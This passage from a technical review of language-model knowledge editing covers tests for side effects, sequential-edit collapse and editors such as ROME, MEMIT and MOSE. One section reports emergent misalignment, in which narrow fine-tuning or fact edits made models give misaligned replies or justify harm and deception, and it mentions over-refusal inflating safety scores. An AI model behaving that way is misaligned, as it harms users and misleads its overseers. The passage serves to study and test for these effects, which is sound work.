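Comparing individual answers before and after an edit also reveals changes that cancel out in the overall accuracy. If 150 of 1,000 answers go from right to wrong and another 150 go from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same even though 30% of the results have changed.

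Smaller drops take far more questions to detect. If 6% of answers change, as in this example, an 80% chance of detecting a true 1-point drop requires about 4,700 questions. Rewordings of the same question tend to succeed or fail together, so a hundred questions with ten rewordings each provide less evidence than 1,000 separate questions.

### Expert routing as an internal measure

One can also look for side effects inside the model. In a mixture-of-experts model, an edit in an early layer changes the vectors that reach the routers in later layers, and those routers may then pick different experts, even for text unrelated to the edit. *Scalable Knowledge Editing for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs via Tensor-Structured Updates* (Maksimov, Aletov and colleagues, 2026) lists GPT-OSS, DeepSeek-V4 and Qwen3.6 among the leading models with this design.

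*MoEEdit* (Gu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measures how much an edit changes which experts the model chooses. It divides the number of experts chosen both before and after the edit by the number of different experts chosen at either point. Qwen3-30B-A3B picks eight of its 128 experts for each token. If seven stay the same, nine different experts are involved and the similarity is 7/9, or 78%. If only three stay the same, it is 3/13, or 23%.

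Gu and colleagues made 1,000 CounterFact edits to this model in batches of 50, then compared its routing on unrelated prompts with its routing before the edits. After plain fine-tuning, similarity in the later layers was 25% to 31%, so typically only three or four of the eight experts were the same. Similarity was 49% to 53% with FT-L and 87% to 90% with their own editor, MoEEdit. MoEEdit extends AlphaEdit's projection to each expert separately, and without the projection its similarity fell to about 73%.

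Routing drift is a useful early warning of side effects, but it is not one itself. Routers give some of the chosen experts very little weight, and swapping those hardly changes the output. In the same experiments, two other editors, UnKE and AdaLoRA, had almost identical locality scores on CounterFact (48%), although routing similarity averaged about 45% for UnKE and 22% for AdaLoRA. Behavioural tests are therefore still needed when drift is small, and more of them are warranted when it is large.

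### Why fact questions are not enough

None of the measures so far would reliably detect a change in how a model treats people. A model can start behaving badly and still answer correctly that Montesquieu spoke French. The clearest example of such a change is emergent misalignment, the broad bad behaviour that can follow narrow fine-tuning. Betley and colleagues described it in 2025 in models trained on tasks such as writing insecure code. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reproduced the effect by fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice. Misaligned replies rose from 0% to 40.7%, and the model's score on a test of honesty fell from 56.3% to 46.2%.

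A short list of safety questions can also easily miss the harm. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the harm as broad but uneven across questions. If a fine-tuned model behaves badly on ten out of 50 kinds of question, a tester who tries five kinds at random has a 31% chance of seeing nothing wrong. Zhang and colleagues found that a model's internal vectors for a question before fine-tuning helped to predict how badly it would answer afterwards, which might one day help testers choose better questions.

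These experiments trained models on many examples of bad conduct, so they don't show that correcting a fact such as an actress's mother tongue would make a model behave badly. The risk is greater when the training examples contain bad conduct, as they do when someone fine-tunes a copy of a model on toxic text to obtain a task vector.

There is some evidence that edits to facts can affect conduct as well. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, made ten zsRE edits with ROME to a Llama-3-8B base model and compared the text that the two versions wrote. Their method works as follows:

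1. Both models reply freely to the same groups of related prompts.
2. For each group, a language model reads about 20 pairs of replies and proposes a description of how the two models differ.
3. Another language model gets this description and new replies without knowing which model wrote them, and scores how well each one fits either model.
4. A statistical test keeps the descriptions that distinguish the models better than chance, with a correction for the large number of tests.

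On average, 41 of 135 descriptions passed on prompts about personality and values, and 37 of 50 on prompts about people and social groups. The edited model often changed the subject to the politics of Belarus, Albania or the USSR. One of the ten edits concerned Tirana, the Albanian capital, so the edited facts seem to have affected answers on other topics. The model also turned conversations into questionnaires and was more willing to justify harm or deception. A standard personality test based only on the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" had shown almost no change.

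The differences were moderate, with confirmed descriptions averaging between 0.63 and 0.71 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The method confirmed none of 135 descriptions on the personality prompts for a model that had unlearned Harry Potter, so it doesn't find differences everywhere. But the moderate differences came from one set of ten edits to one model, and general damage from the editor could also make a model wander off topic. A perplexity test on the same edited model would help to show whether general damage is the explanation. The full set of 200 descriptions costs around $18, or about $0.09 each, which is affordable for anyone about to release an edited model.

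Safety tests should cover both harmful and harmless requests. *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026) notes earlier findings that edits can introduce hidden harms, and it tests a ROME-edited Llama-2-7B-Chat on six sets of harmful questions. It also measures excessive caution and general usefulness, which would expose refusals like those that inflated DINM's safety scores. The choice of tests is sound, but one editor and one model are too few to support general conclusions about editing and safety.

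### What a clean result supports

A test that finds no change is evidence about prompts with the same template and the same way of choosing words, and more prompts make that evidence stronger. If the top word stays the same on all of 1,000 randomly chosen neighbourhood prompts, the true rate of change among such prompts is probably below 0.3%. If an edit makes 25 of 1,000 benchmark answers wrong and corrects 25 others, the best estimate is no drop, but the data are also consistent with a drop of up to about 1.4 points. The accurate claim is therefore "no drop larger than about 1.4 points" rather than "no effect on general ability".

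The tester should set acceptable limits before seeing the results. In 20 separate tests at the usual 5% level, one will give a false alarm on average even if the edit did no harm, and a tester who sets the limits afterwards may be tempted to dismiss real harm as another false alarm. For free text, comparing two sets of replies from the base model shows how much replies differ by chance alone.

Tests will usually miss rare failures. If an edit makes a model say something harmful once in 10,000 conversations, a test with 1,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of missing it. In a product with a million conversations a day, the edited model would give about 100 such replies every day.

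## Making many edits and maintaining them

A model in regular use needs repeated corrections. Someone may edit its answer about Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue one week and its answer about the name of a prime minister the next. In sequential editing, each new edit starts from weights that earlier edits have changed. As edits accumulate, the model tends to lose earlier ones, learn new ones less well and get worse at unrelated tasks.

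*On the Superimposed Noise Accumulation Problem in Sequential Knowledge Editing* (Cao, Cai and colleagues, 2026) summarises studies from 2024 that drew attention to the damage caused by repeated edits. Gupta and colleagues showed that many edits in a row degrade a model, and a study led by Wanli Yang found that perplexity is a good way to detect a collapse. Researchers have since studied why the damage builds up and how long an editor can delay it.

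### Why edits interfere with one another

A ROME edit adds the product of a column vector $a$ and a row vector $b^\top$ to a weight matrix. The row determines how strongly the edit responds to a key, and the column determines what it then adds to the value. After $n$ such edits, the key $k$ gets the value

$$
Wk + \sum_{i=1}^{n} (b_i \cdot k)\, a_i .
$$

Darrieux's key should activate only the edit about her, but it usually activates the others slightly too. In an example from Cao and colleagues, one edit changes Tanya Lopert's mother tongue to English, and two others change Michel Denisot's to Russian and Jean Auguste's to Dutch. The question about Lopert activates all three edits, and the model answers "Russian".

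The total disturbance depends on the directions of the shifts that the edits cause. Suppose each edit shifts its own subject's value by a distance of 1, and 100 other edits respond to Darrieux's key at 2% of full strength. If their shifts all point the same way, they move her value by 2, twice as far as her own edit does. If the shifts are at right angles to one another, the total is only $\sqrt{100 \times 0.02^2} = 0.2$. Cao and colleagues measured this disturbance in GPT-2 XL and Llama-3-8B. As the disturbance grew, reliability fell slowly at first, then sharply past a certain level.

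The edited matrices also grow. Li and Chu (2025), in *AdaEdit*, tracked the norm (the square root of the sum of squared entries) of an edited matrix in Llama-2-7B. With ROME, it rose from 117 to 143 after 50 edits and 269 after 100. With MEMIT, it was still 122 after 100 edits, but 6,307 after 500 and 9,291 after 1,000. A matrix that large can outweigh the contributions of other layers. After 5,000 edits to Llama-3-8B with either ROME or MEMIT, the model scored zero on all five general benchmarks.

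In a smaller experiment, Yang and colleagues used MEMIT to apply 100 QAEdit corrections to Llama-3-8B in five batches of 20. The first batch worked well at first, but its reliability dropped sharply as further batches followed, and the later batches were less successful from the start.

### A thousand QAEdit corrections in a row

Yang and colleagues also made 1,000 QAEdit corrections one after another. The table shows percentages averaged over Llama-2-7B-chat, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, except for MEND, which ran only on the first two. In the realistic test, the model writes its own answer.

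| Editor | Reliability, usual test | Reliability, realistic test | Locality, realistic test |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 95.3 | 40.5 | 9.3 |
| WISE | 68.8 | 10.9 | 9.7 |
| GRACE | 38.5 | 1.8 | 100 |
| MEMIT | 3.8 | 0.1 | 0 |
| ROME | 6.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| MEND | 0 | 0 | 0 |

FT-M was the only editor with usable reliability. The others averaged 2.8%. (The paper's text gives 9.3% for them, but that average includes FT-M.) However, models edited with FT-M changed about nine in ten of their unrelated answers. GRACE changed none but learned almost nothing, as in the single-edit test.

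On Llama-3-8B, larger batches helped MEMIT but harmed FT-M. MEMIT did best with all the edits in one batch, where it can fit all the new values together. FT-M did best with one edit at a time. Yang and colleagues suggest that because FT-M's loss covers the whole batch, training can leave individual facts poorly learned. Neither editor reached 30% reliability at 1,000 edits with any batch size.

Fine-tuning in batches can work, despite the FT-M result. LocFT-BF does it successfully because it goes through the whole set of edits many times.

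### A theory of why small edits do large damage

Ren and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. A layer's output vectors for ordinary text vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. A shift too small to matter in a direction with a lot of variation can exceed the entire normal range of a direction with little.

To measure this, they run the model on $n$ prompts, subtract the average vector and put the results into the columns of a matrix. Its singular value decomposition gives a set of directions at right angles to one another, each with a singular value $\sigma_k$. Along direction $k$, the typical size of an ordinary vector is $\sigma_k/\sqrt{n}$. If an edit shifts the vector by $c_k$ in that direction, the distortion relative to the normal scale is

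$$
R_k = \frac{|c_k|}{\sigma_k/\sqrt{n}} = \frac{\sqrt{n}\,|c_k|}{\sigma_k}.
$$

Suppose there are 10,000 prompts and the singular value is 0.01. The normal scale is then 0.01/100 = 0.0001, so a shift of 0.001 gives $R = 10$. In a direction with a singular value of 100, the same shift gives $R = 0.001$. Real models have an even wider range of singular values. In layer 30 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the largest was 4,922 and the smallest about 0.00004.

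The theory makes three assumptions:

- the layer's vectors barely vary in some directions, which Ren and colleagues call dimensional collapse;
- a single edit is small enough for a linear approximation of its effect;
- the directions themselves stay roughly the same over a short series of edits.

If every edit also pushes in the same direction, which is the worst case, $R$ grows in proportion to the number of edits, so 100 edits give 100 times the distortion of one. If the pushes were independent and random, the distortion would typically grow with the square root of the number of edits, so 100 edits would give about 10 times the distortion.

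The assumption of stable directions can soon fail, and edits are lost as it does. Ren and colleagues compared the ten strongest directions in layer 30 before and after editing, scoring their agreement from 0 to 1. With ROME, agreement was 0.97 after ten edits, 0.27 after 20 and 0.03 after 50, while reliability was 73%, 43% and 2%. With AlphaEdit, agreement was still 0.97 after 1,000 edits, and reliability was 74%.

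$R$ alone is a poorer guide. One AlphaEdit edit pushed it above 1 in 4,095 of the 4,096 directions in layer 30, yet AlphaEdit lasted longest of the weight editors. One MEND edit pushed it above 1 in a single direction, and MEND had failed completely by the tenth edit. ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit compute different updates, but they shifted the model's vectors by the same average distance, to two decimal places, in all five layers measured from 10 to 30. Part of that shift may come from the measurement rather than the edits.

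Over a series of edits, a higher $R$ went with lower reliability for MEMIT (rank correlation −0.96), ROME (−0.86) and WISE (−0.77), but not clearly for AlphaEdit (−0.20). This is weak evidence that a higher $R$ lowers reliability, because anything else that grows with the number of edits would show a similar correlation. Ren and colleagues present the theory as a hypothesis to test, and say their results do not rule out changing the weights under carefully controlled conditions.

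### How quickly each editor fails

Their experiments are useful whether or not the theory is right. The table shows the reliability, in percent, of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the number of zsRE edits grows. The model writes its own answers, and another language model judges them.

| Editor | 1 edit | 10 | 50 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 83 | 83 | 83 | 80 | 74 |
| MEMIT | 79 | 74 | 75 | 71 | 0 |
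| ROME | 80 | 73 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| MEND | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| WISE | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A model edited with MEMIT was nearly as reliable after 500 edits as after the first ten, but it was useless by the thousandth. Because reliability can collapse with so little warning, a team needs to test it after every batch of edits and keep the last version that passed.

How well AlphaEdit holds up over many edits depends on its settings and on the model. A weak limit on the size of each update gave higher reliability on single edits (86.6%, against 65.0% with a limit ten times as strong), but the stronger limit gave higher reliability after the full series (66.7% against 37.2%). On Llama-2-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct, neither setting kept reliability above 0.2%.

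Larger models did not retain edits any better. ROME's reliability fell from 68.5% for single edits to 0.1% after the series on Qwen3-14B, and from 57.4% to 0.5% on Llama-2-13B.

Edits about events were harder than edits about single facts. An event such as the founding of a company involves several people, places and roles. For the weight editors, Ren and colleagues had GPT-4o split each event into separate facts. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 7.1% of questions about the events correctly before any edit, and 14.2% after a series of these edits with AlphaEdit. With SCR, which retrieves the original description and adds it to the prompt, the model answered 53.0% correctly.

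### Editing a reasoning model

Reasoning models have more chances to depart from an edit before they answer. Ren and colleagues tested this on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B with zsRE. All figures are percentages.

| Editor | Reliability, single edits | Reliability, sequence | Generalisation, sequence | Locality, sequence | Portability, sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 | 3 | 15.5 | 4.4 |
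| ROME | 36 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MEND | 36 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AlphaEdit | 43 | 46 | 35 | 8.0 | 7.6 |
| GRACE | 31 | 38 | 3 | 15.5 | 4.0 |
| SCR | 85 | 90 | 90 | 15.5 | 45.3 |

The locality column measures how often answers to unrelated questions match an answer key. The unedited model scores 15.5, so that is the baseline, rather than 100. AlphaEdit lost about half of the correct answers, while GRACE and SCR had no net loss.

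However, SCR changed many of the unrelated answers. A separate zsRE test compared each output word for word with the unedited model's. After sequential edits, 46.0% of outputs were identical with SCR, 1.3% with AlphaEdit and 100% with GRACE. Some of the changes with SCR may be harmless differences in wording.

SCR's lead in reliability and portability is too large to dismiss, although the comparison favors SCR because the stored sentence contains the answer and every edited question has a match in the store. Three of the five people who wrote the paper had also proposed SCR.

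AlphaEdit preserved the model's ability to reason, but that is not enough to make the model use a new fact when it reasons. After 100 edits with AlphaEdit, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 53.1%, compared with 53.5% before editing. With ROME, it was 50.7% after ten edits and zero after 100. With MEND, it was zero after ten.

The edits failed in several ways. One edit named Dagobert as the father of Eteocles, a figure from Greek myth. The model's reply began with "Dagobert" but then switched to Clovis I, another Frankish king. The edit had apparently linked Eteocles to Frankish history without making the model settle on the new answer. Another edit placed the star Tau Herculis in a constellation called "Hornax", but the model treated Hornax as the name of the star and answered "Hercules". After an edit about the name of Kanye West's child, the model went off topic and described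 a film role that it had invented for him. A test that reads only the first word of the reply would count at least the Dagobert edit as a success.

### Keeping new edits away from old ones

The strongest objection to these results is that they mostly concern older editors. AdaEdit, DeltaEdit and MOSE are all designed for long series of edits, and each is meant to reduce interference in a different way.

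AdaEdit builds on MEMIT. Li and Chu examined 500 MEMIT edits and found that keeping only 20% of the entries in each update did not reduce success. AdaEdit therefore breaks each update into rank-one parts, keeps the strongest and sets the small entries of their vectors to zero. It then rescales the vectors to their original length and reassembles the update. It also computes the new values from the feed-forward step alone, to reduce overlap between the values for different facts.

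DeltaEdit, from Cao and colleagues, builds on AlphaEdit, which limits how strongly an edit responds to other keys but not what the edit adds when it does respond. During the search for a new value, DeltaEdit checks how strongly earlier edits respond to the key. If the response exceeds a moving threshold, it restricts the new column vector to directions that earlier edits have hardly used. This corresponds to the right-angle case in the example with 100 edits, where the total disturbance is 0.2 instead of 2.

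MOSE changes the arithmetic of the edit. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models*, blame additive updates for increasing both the norm of the matrix and its condition number, the ratio of its largest singular value to its smallest non-zero one. A matrix with a high condition number amplifies some inputs far more than others. MOSE multiplies $W$ by an orthogonal matrix $Q$, which can rotate or reflect vectors but never changes their length. Both quantities therefore stay exactly the same. With keys to preserve in $K_0$, edit keys in $K_1$ and wanted values in $V_1$, it solves

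$$
\min_{Q^\top Q = I} \; \lambda \|QWK_0 - WK_0\|^2 + \|QWK_1 - V_1\|^2 .
$$

This problem has the exact solution $Q = UZ^\top$, where $U\Sigma Z^\top$ is the singular value decomposition of $BA^\top$. The matrix $A$ contains $\sqrt{\lambda}\,WK_0$ and $WK_1$ side by side, and $B$ contains the corresponding targets, $\sqrt{\lambda}\,WK_0$ and $V_1$.

A stable norm and condition number are not enough to protect facts. A random rotation would preserve both and still scramble every value in the matrix, so the protection has to come from the first term of the problem. A rotation also cannot change a value's length, so MOSE can only approximate a target value whose length differs from the old one.

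The table gives CounterFact results on Llama-3-8B, in percent. Each cell shows reliability, generalisation and locality in that order.

| Method and test | New method | AlphaEdit in the same test |
|---|---|---|
| AdaEdit, 3,000 single edits | 97.3 / 91.2 / 68.2 | 97.2 / 90.9 / 68.5 |
| DeltaEdit, 3,000 single edits | 93.9 / 56.5 / 34.2 | 77.1 / 53.9 / 17.6 |
| MOSE, 4,000 single edits | 98.9 / 98.6 / 89.7 | 90.2 / 82.6 / 78.3 |
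| MOSE, 500 batches of ten | 94.2 / 93.6 / 88.2 | 82.2 / 78.4 / 70.9 |

Each paper scores edits differently, so results are comparable only within a row. DeltaEdit's figures, for instance, count an edit as successful only if the right token is the most probable of all. AdaEdit edits about as well as AlphaEdit and preserves general ability slightly better. After 5,000 edits, its average over five benchmarks was 65.5, compared with 64.5 for AlphaEdit and 68.5 before editing. DeltaEdit's gain is large on CounterFact but almost disappears on zsRE, where reliability was 94.9% against 94.5%. Cao and colleagues attribute this to zsRE's more varied answers, which cause less interference. MOSE has the clearest lead. Its main results also include Qwen2.5-7B, where its reliability after 4,000 edits was 99.8%, against 95.2% for AlphaEdit.

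The longest of these runs is AdaEdit's, at 10,000 edits, followed by 5,000 for MOSE and 3,000 for DeltaEdit. These runs show that a model can take thousands of edits without collapsing, but they are weaker evidence that it will use the new facts when it writes freely. Jung and colleagues made 1,000 edits to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with facts from MQuAKE and tested them under both teacher forcing and free generation. Under teacher forcing, GLIME and AlphaEdit had similar reliability, at 93.7% and 91.2%. In free generation, reliability fell to 83.0% for GLIME and 60.4% for AlphaEdit. Both did much worse on questions that chain several facts, where GLIME scored 18.4% and AlphaEdit 7.9%. Until someone tests AdaEdit, MOSE and DeltaEdit similarly, their scores are best read as upper limits on how well they would do in free generation.

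### What each family costs to maintain

The families differ as much in upkeep as in accuracy. The entries on removing edits and on later fine-tuning are inferred mainly from how the methods work, not from direct tests.

| Family | Time per edit | Delay for each answer | Removing one edit | After later fine-tuning of the base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | About 0.2 to 0.3 seconds with RLEdit or LocFT-BF | None | Retrain without it, or return to a saved copy | Retest every edit |
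| Weight | 12 to 19 seconds | None | Subtract the saved update, then retest later edits | Retest every edit |
| Memory-based | Milliseconds for some stores, longer for GRACE and WISE | From about 3% with WISE to an extra model call with SCR | Delete the entry, except in WISE | Stored text remains usable; GRACE's keys may need recalculation |
| Ensemble | About 0.02 seconds with MELO | A second model with OnceEdit; none after a merge | Delete the module, if it holds only that edit | Retest the modules and the router |

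Xu and colleagues timed the weight editors on one A800 graphics processor. ROME took 12.1 seconds per edit, MEMIT 16.2, AlphaEdit 18.5 and MOSE 18.6. The gradient and ensemble times come from other models and hardware, so the table shows only rough proportions.

Whether editing time or retrieval time matters more depends on traffic. At 18 seconds each, 1,000 weight edits take five hours. If retrieval adds 0.2 seconds to every answer, the added time also totals five hours after 90,000 questions. A busy product could receive that many questions in a day, while an internal tool might take years.

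Developers often fine-tune a model after editing it, for instance to improve its style. Nothing in that training protects the Darrieux edit unless the training data include it. The closest evidence is that FT-M's later edits overwrote many of its earlier ones. Fine-tuning does not overwrite a sentence stored outside the weights, although the model must still use it. GRACE is more vulnerable than a stored sentence because fine-tuning can move a question's vector outside the radius of its stored key. The safest order is to fine-tune first and edit afterwards.

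Subtracting a rank-one update from the weights removes the edit. The update is easy to save because, for the matrix that editors usually change in Llama-2-7B, it consists of two vectors with 15,104 numbers in total, while the matrix itself has 45 million. However, removing an edit can disturb later ones. Suppose $\Delta_1$ is the Darrieux edit and $\Delta_2$ is a later edit with key $k_2$ and target value $v_2$. The editor chose $\Delta_2$ so that $(W + \Delta_1 + \Delta_2)k_2 = v_2$. Removing $\Delta_1$ changes the result to $v_2 - \Delta_1 k_2$, so the error is small only if $\Delta_1 k_2$ is small.

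Multiplying by $Q^\top$ reverses the latest MOSE edit. Removing an older edit means recomputing the product without it, which requires having saved every $Q$. Deleting an entry in GRACE is simple, but the neighbouring entries whose radii shrank to make room for it do not expand again by themselves.

MEMIT's results with one large batch suggest a cleaner way to maintain weight edits. The team keeps the original weights and a dated list of requests, and applies the whole list to those weights whenever an entry changes. To remove an edit, the team deletes its entry and rebuilds. MEMIT spends most of its time searching for new values, but because every rebuild starts from the same weights, the team can reuse saved values and search only for those needed by new or changed entries. This routine avoids the damage from stacking edits, but it does not make a large batch reliable, since MEMIT scored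 under 30% on 1,000 QAEdit corrections.

Someone with the original weights can detect edits by subtracting those weights from the edited ones. As Li and Chu point out, the rank of a MEMIT update cannot exceed the number of edits in its batch. If two versions of a model differ in only a few matrices, and the difference in each has a rank of ten, likely explanations include a handful of edits or a merged LoRA adapter. For a ROME edit, one can also look for the subject by running a list of names through the model and checking which name's key gets the strongest response from the update's row vector.

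Edits are harder to detect without the original weights. One ROME edit to Llama-2-7B raised the norm of the edited matrix only from 117.05 to 117.12, which nobody would notice. After 100 edits the norm was 269, but editing with MOSE would not cause such an increase. A user with only API access can do no more than compare answers over time, and a changed answer could equally come from ordinary retraining or a new system prompt. The developer's log is therefore the only reliable record of which edits a model contains.

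None of these sequential tests used a commercial product. They used open models with at most 14 billion weights and facts from public test sets, so they do not show whether developers edit the weights of deployed models or how well such edits last. Test sets also usually change each fact once, whereas real use would require repeated edits to the same key, for example each time an office has a new holder.
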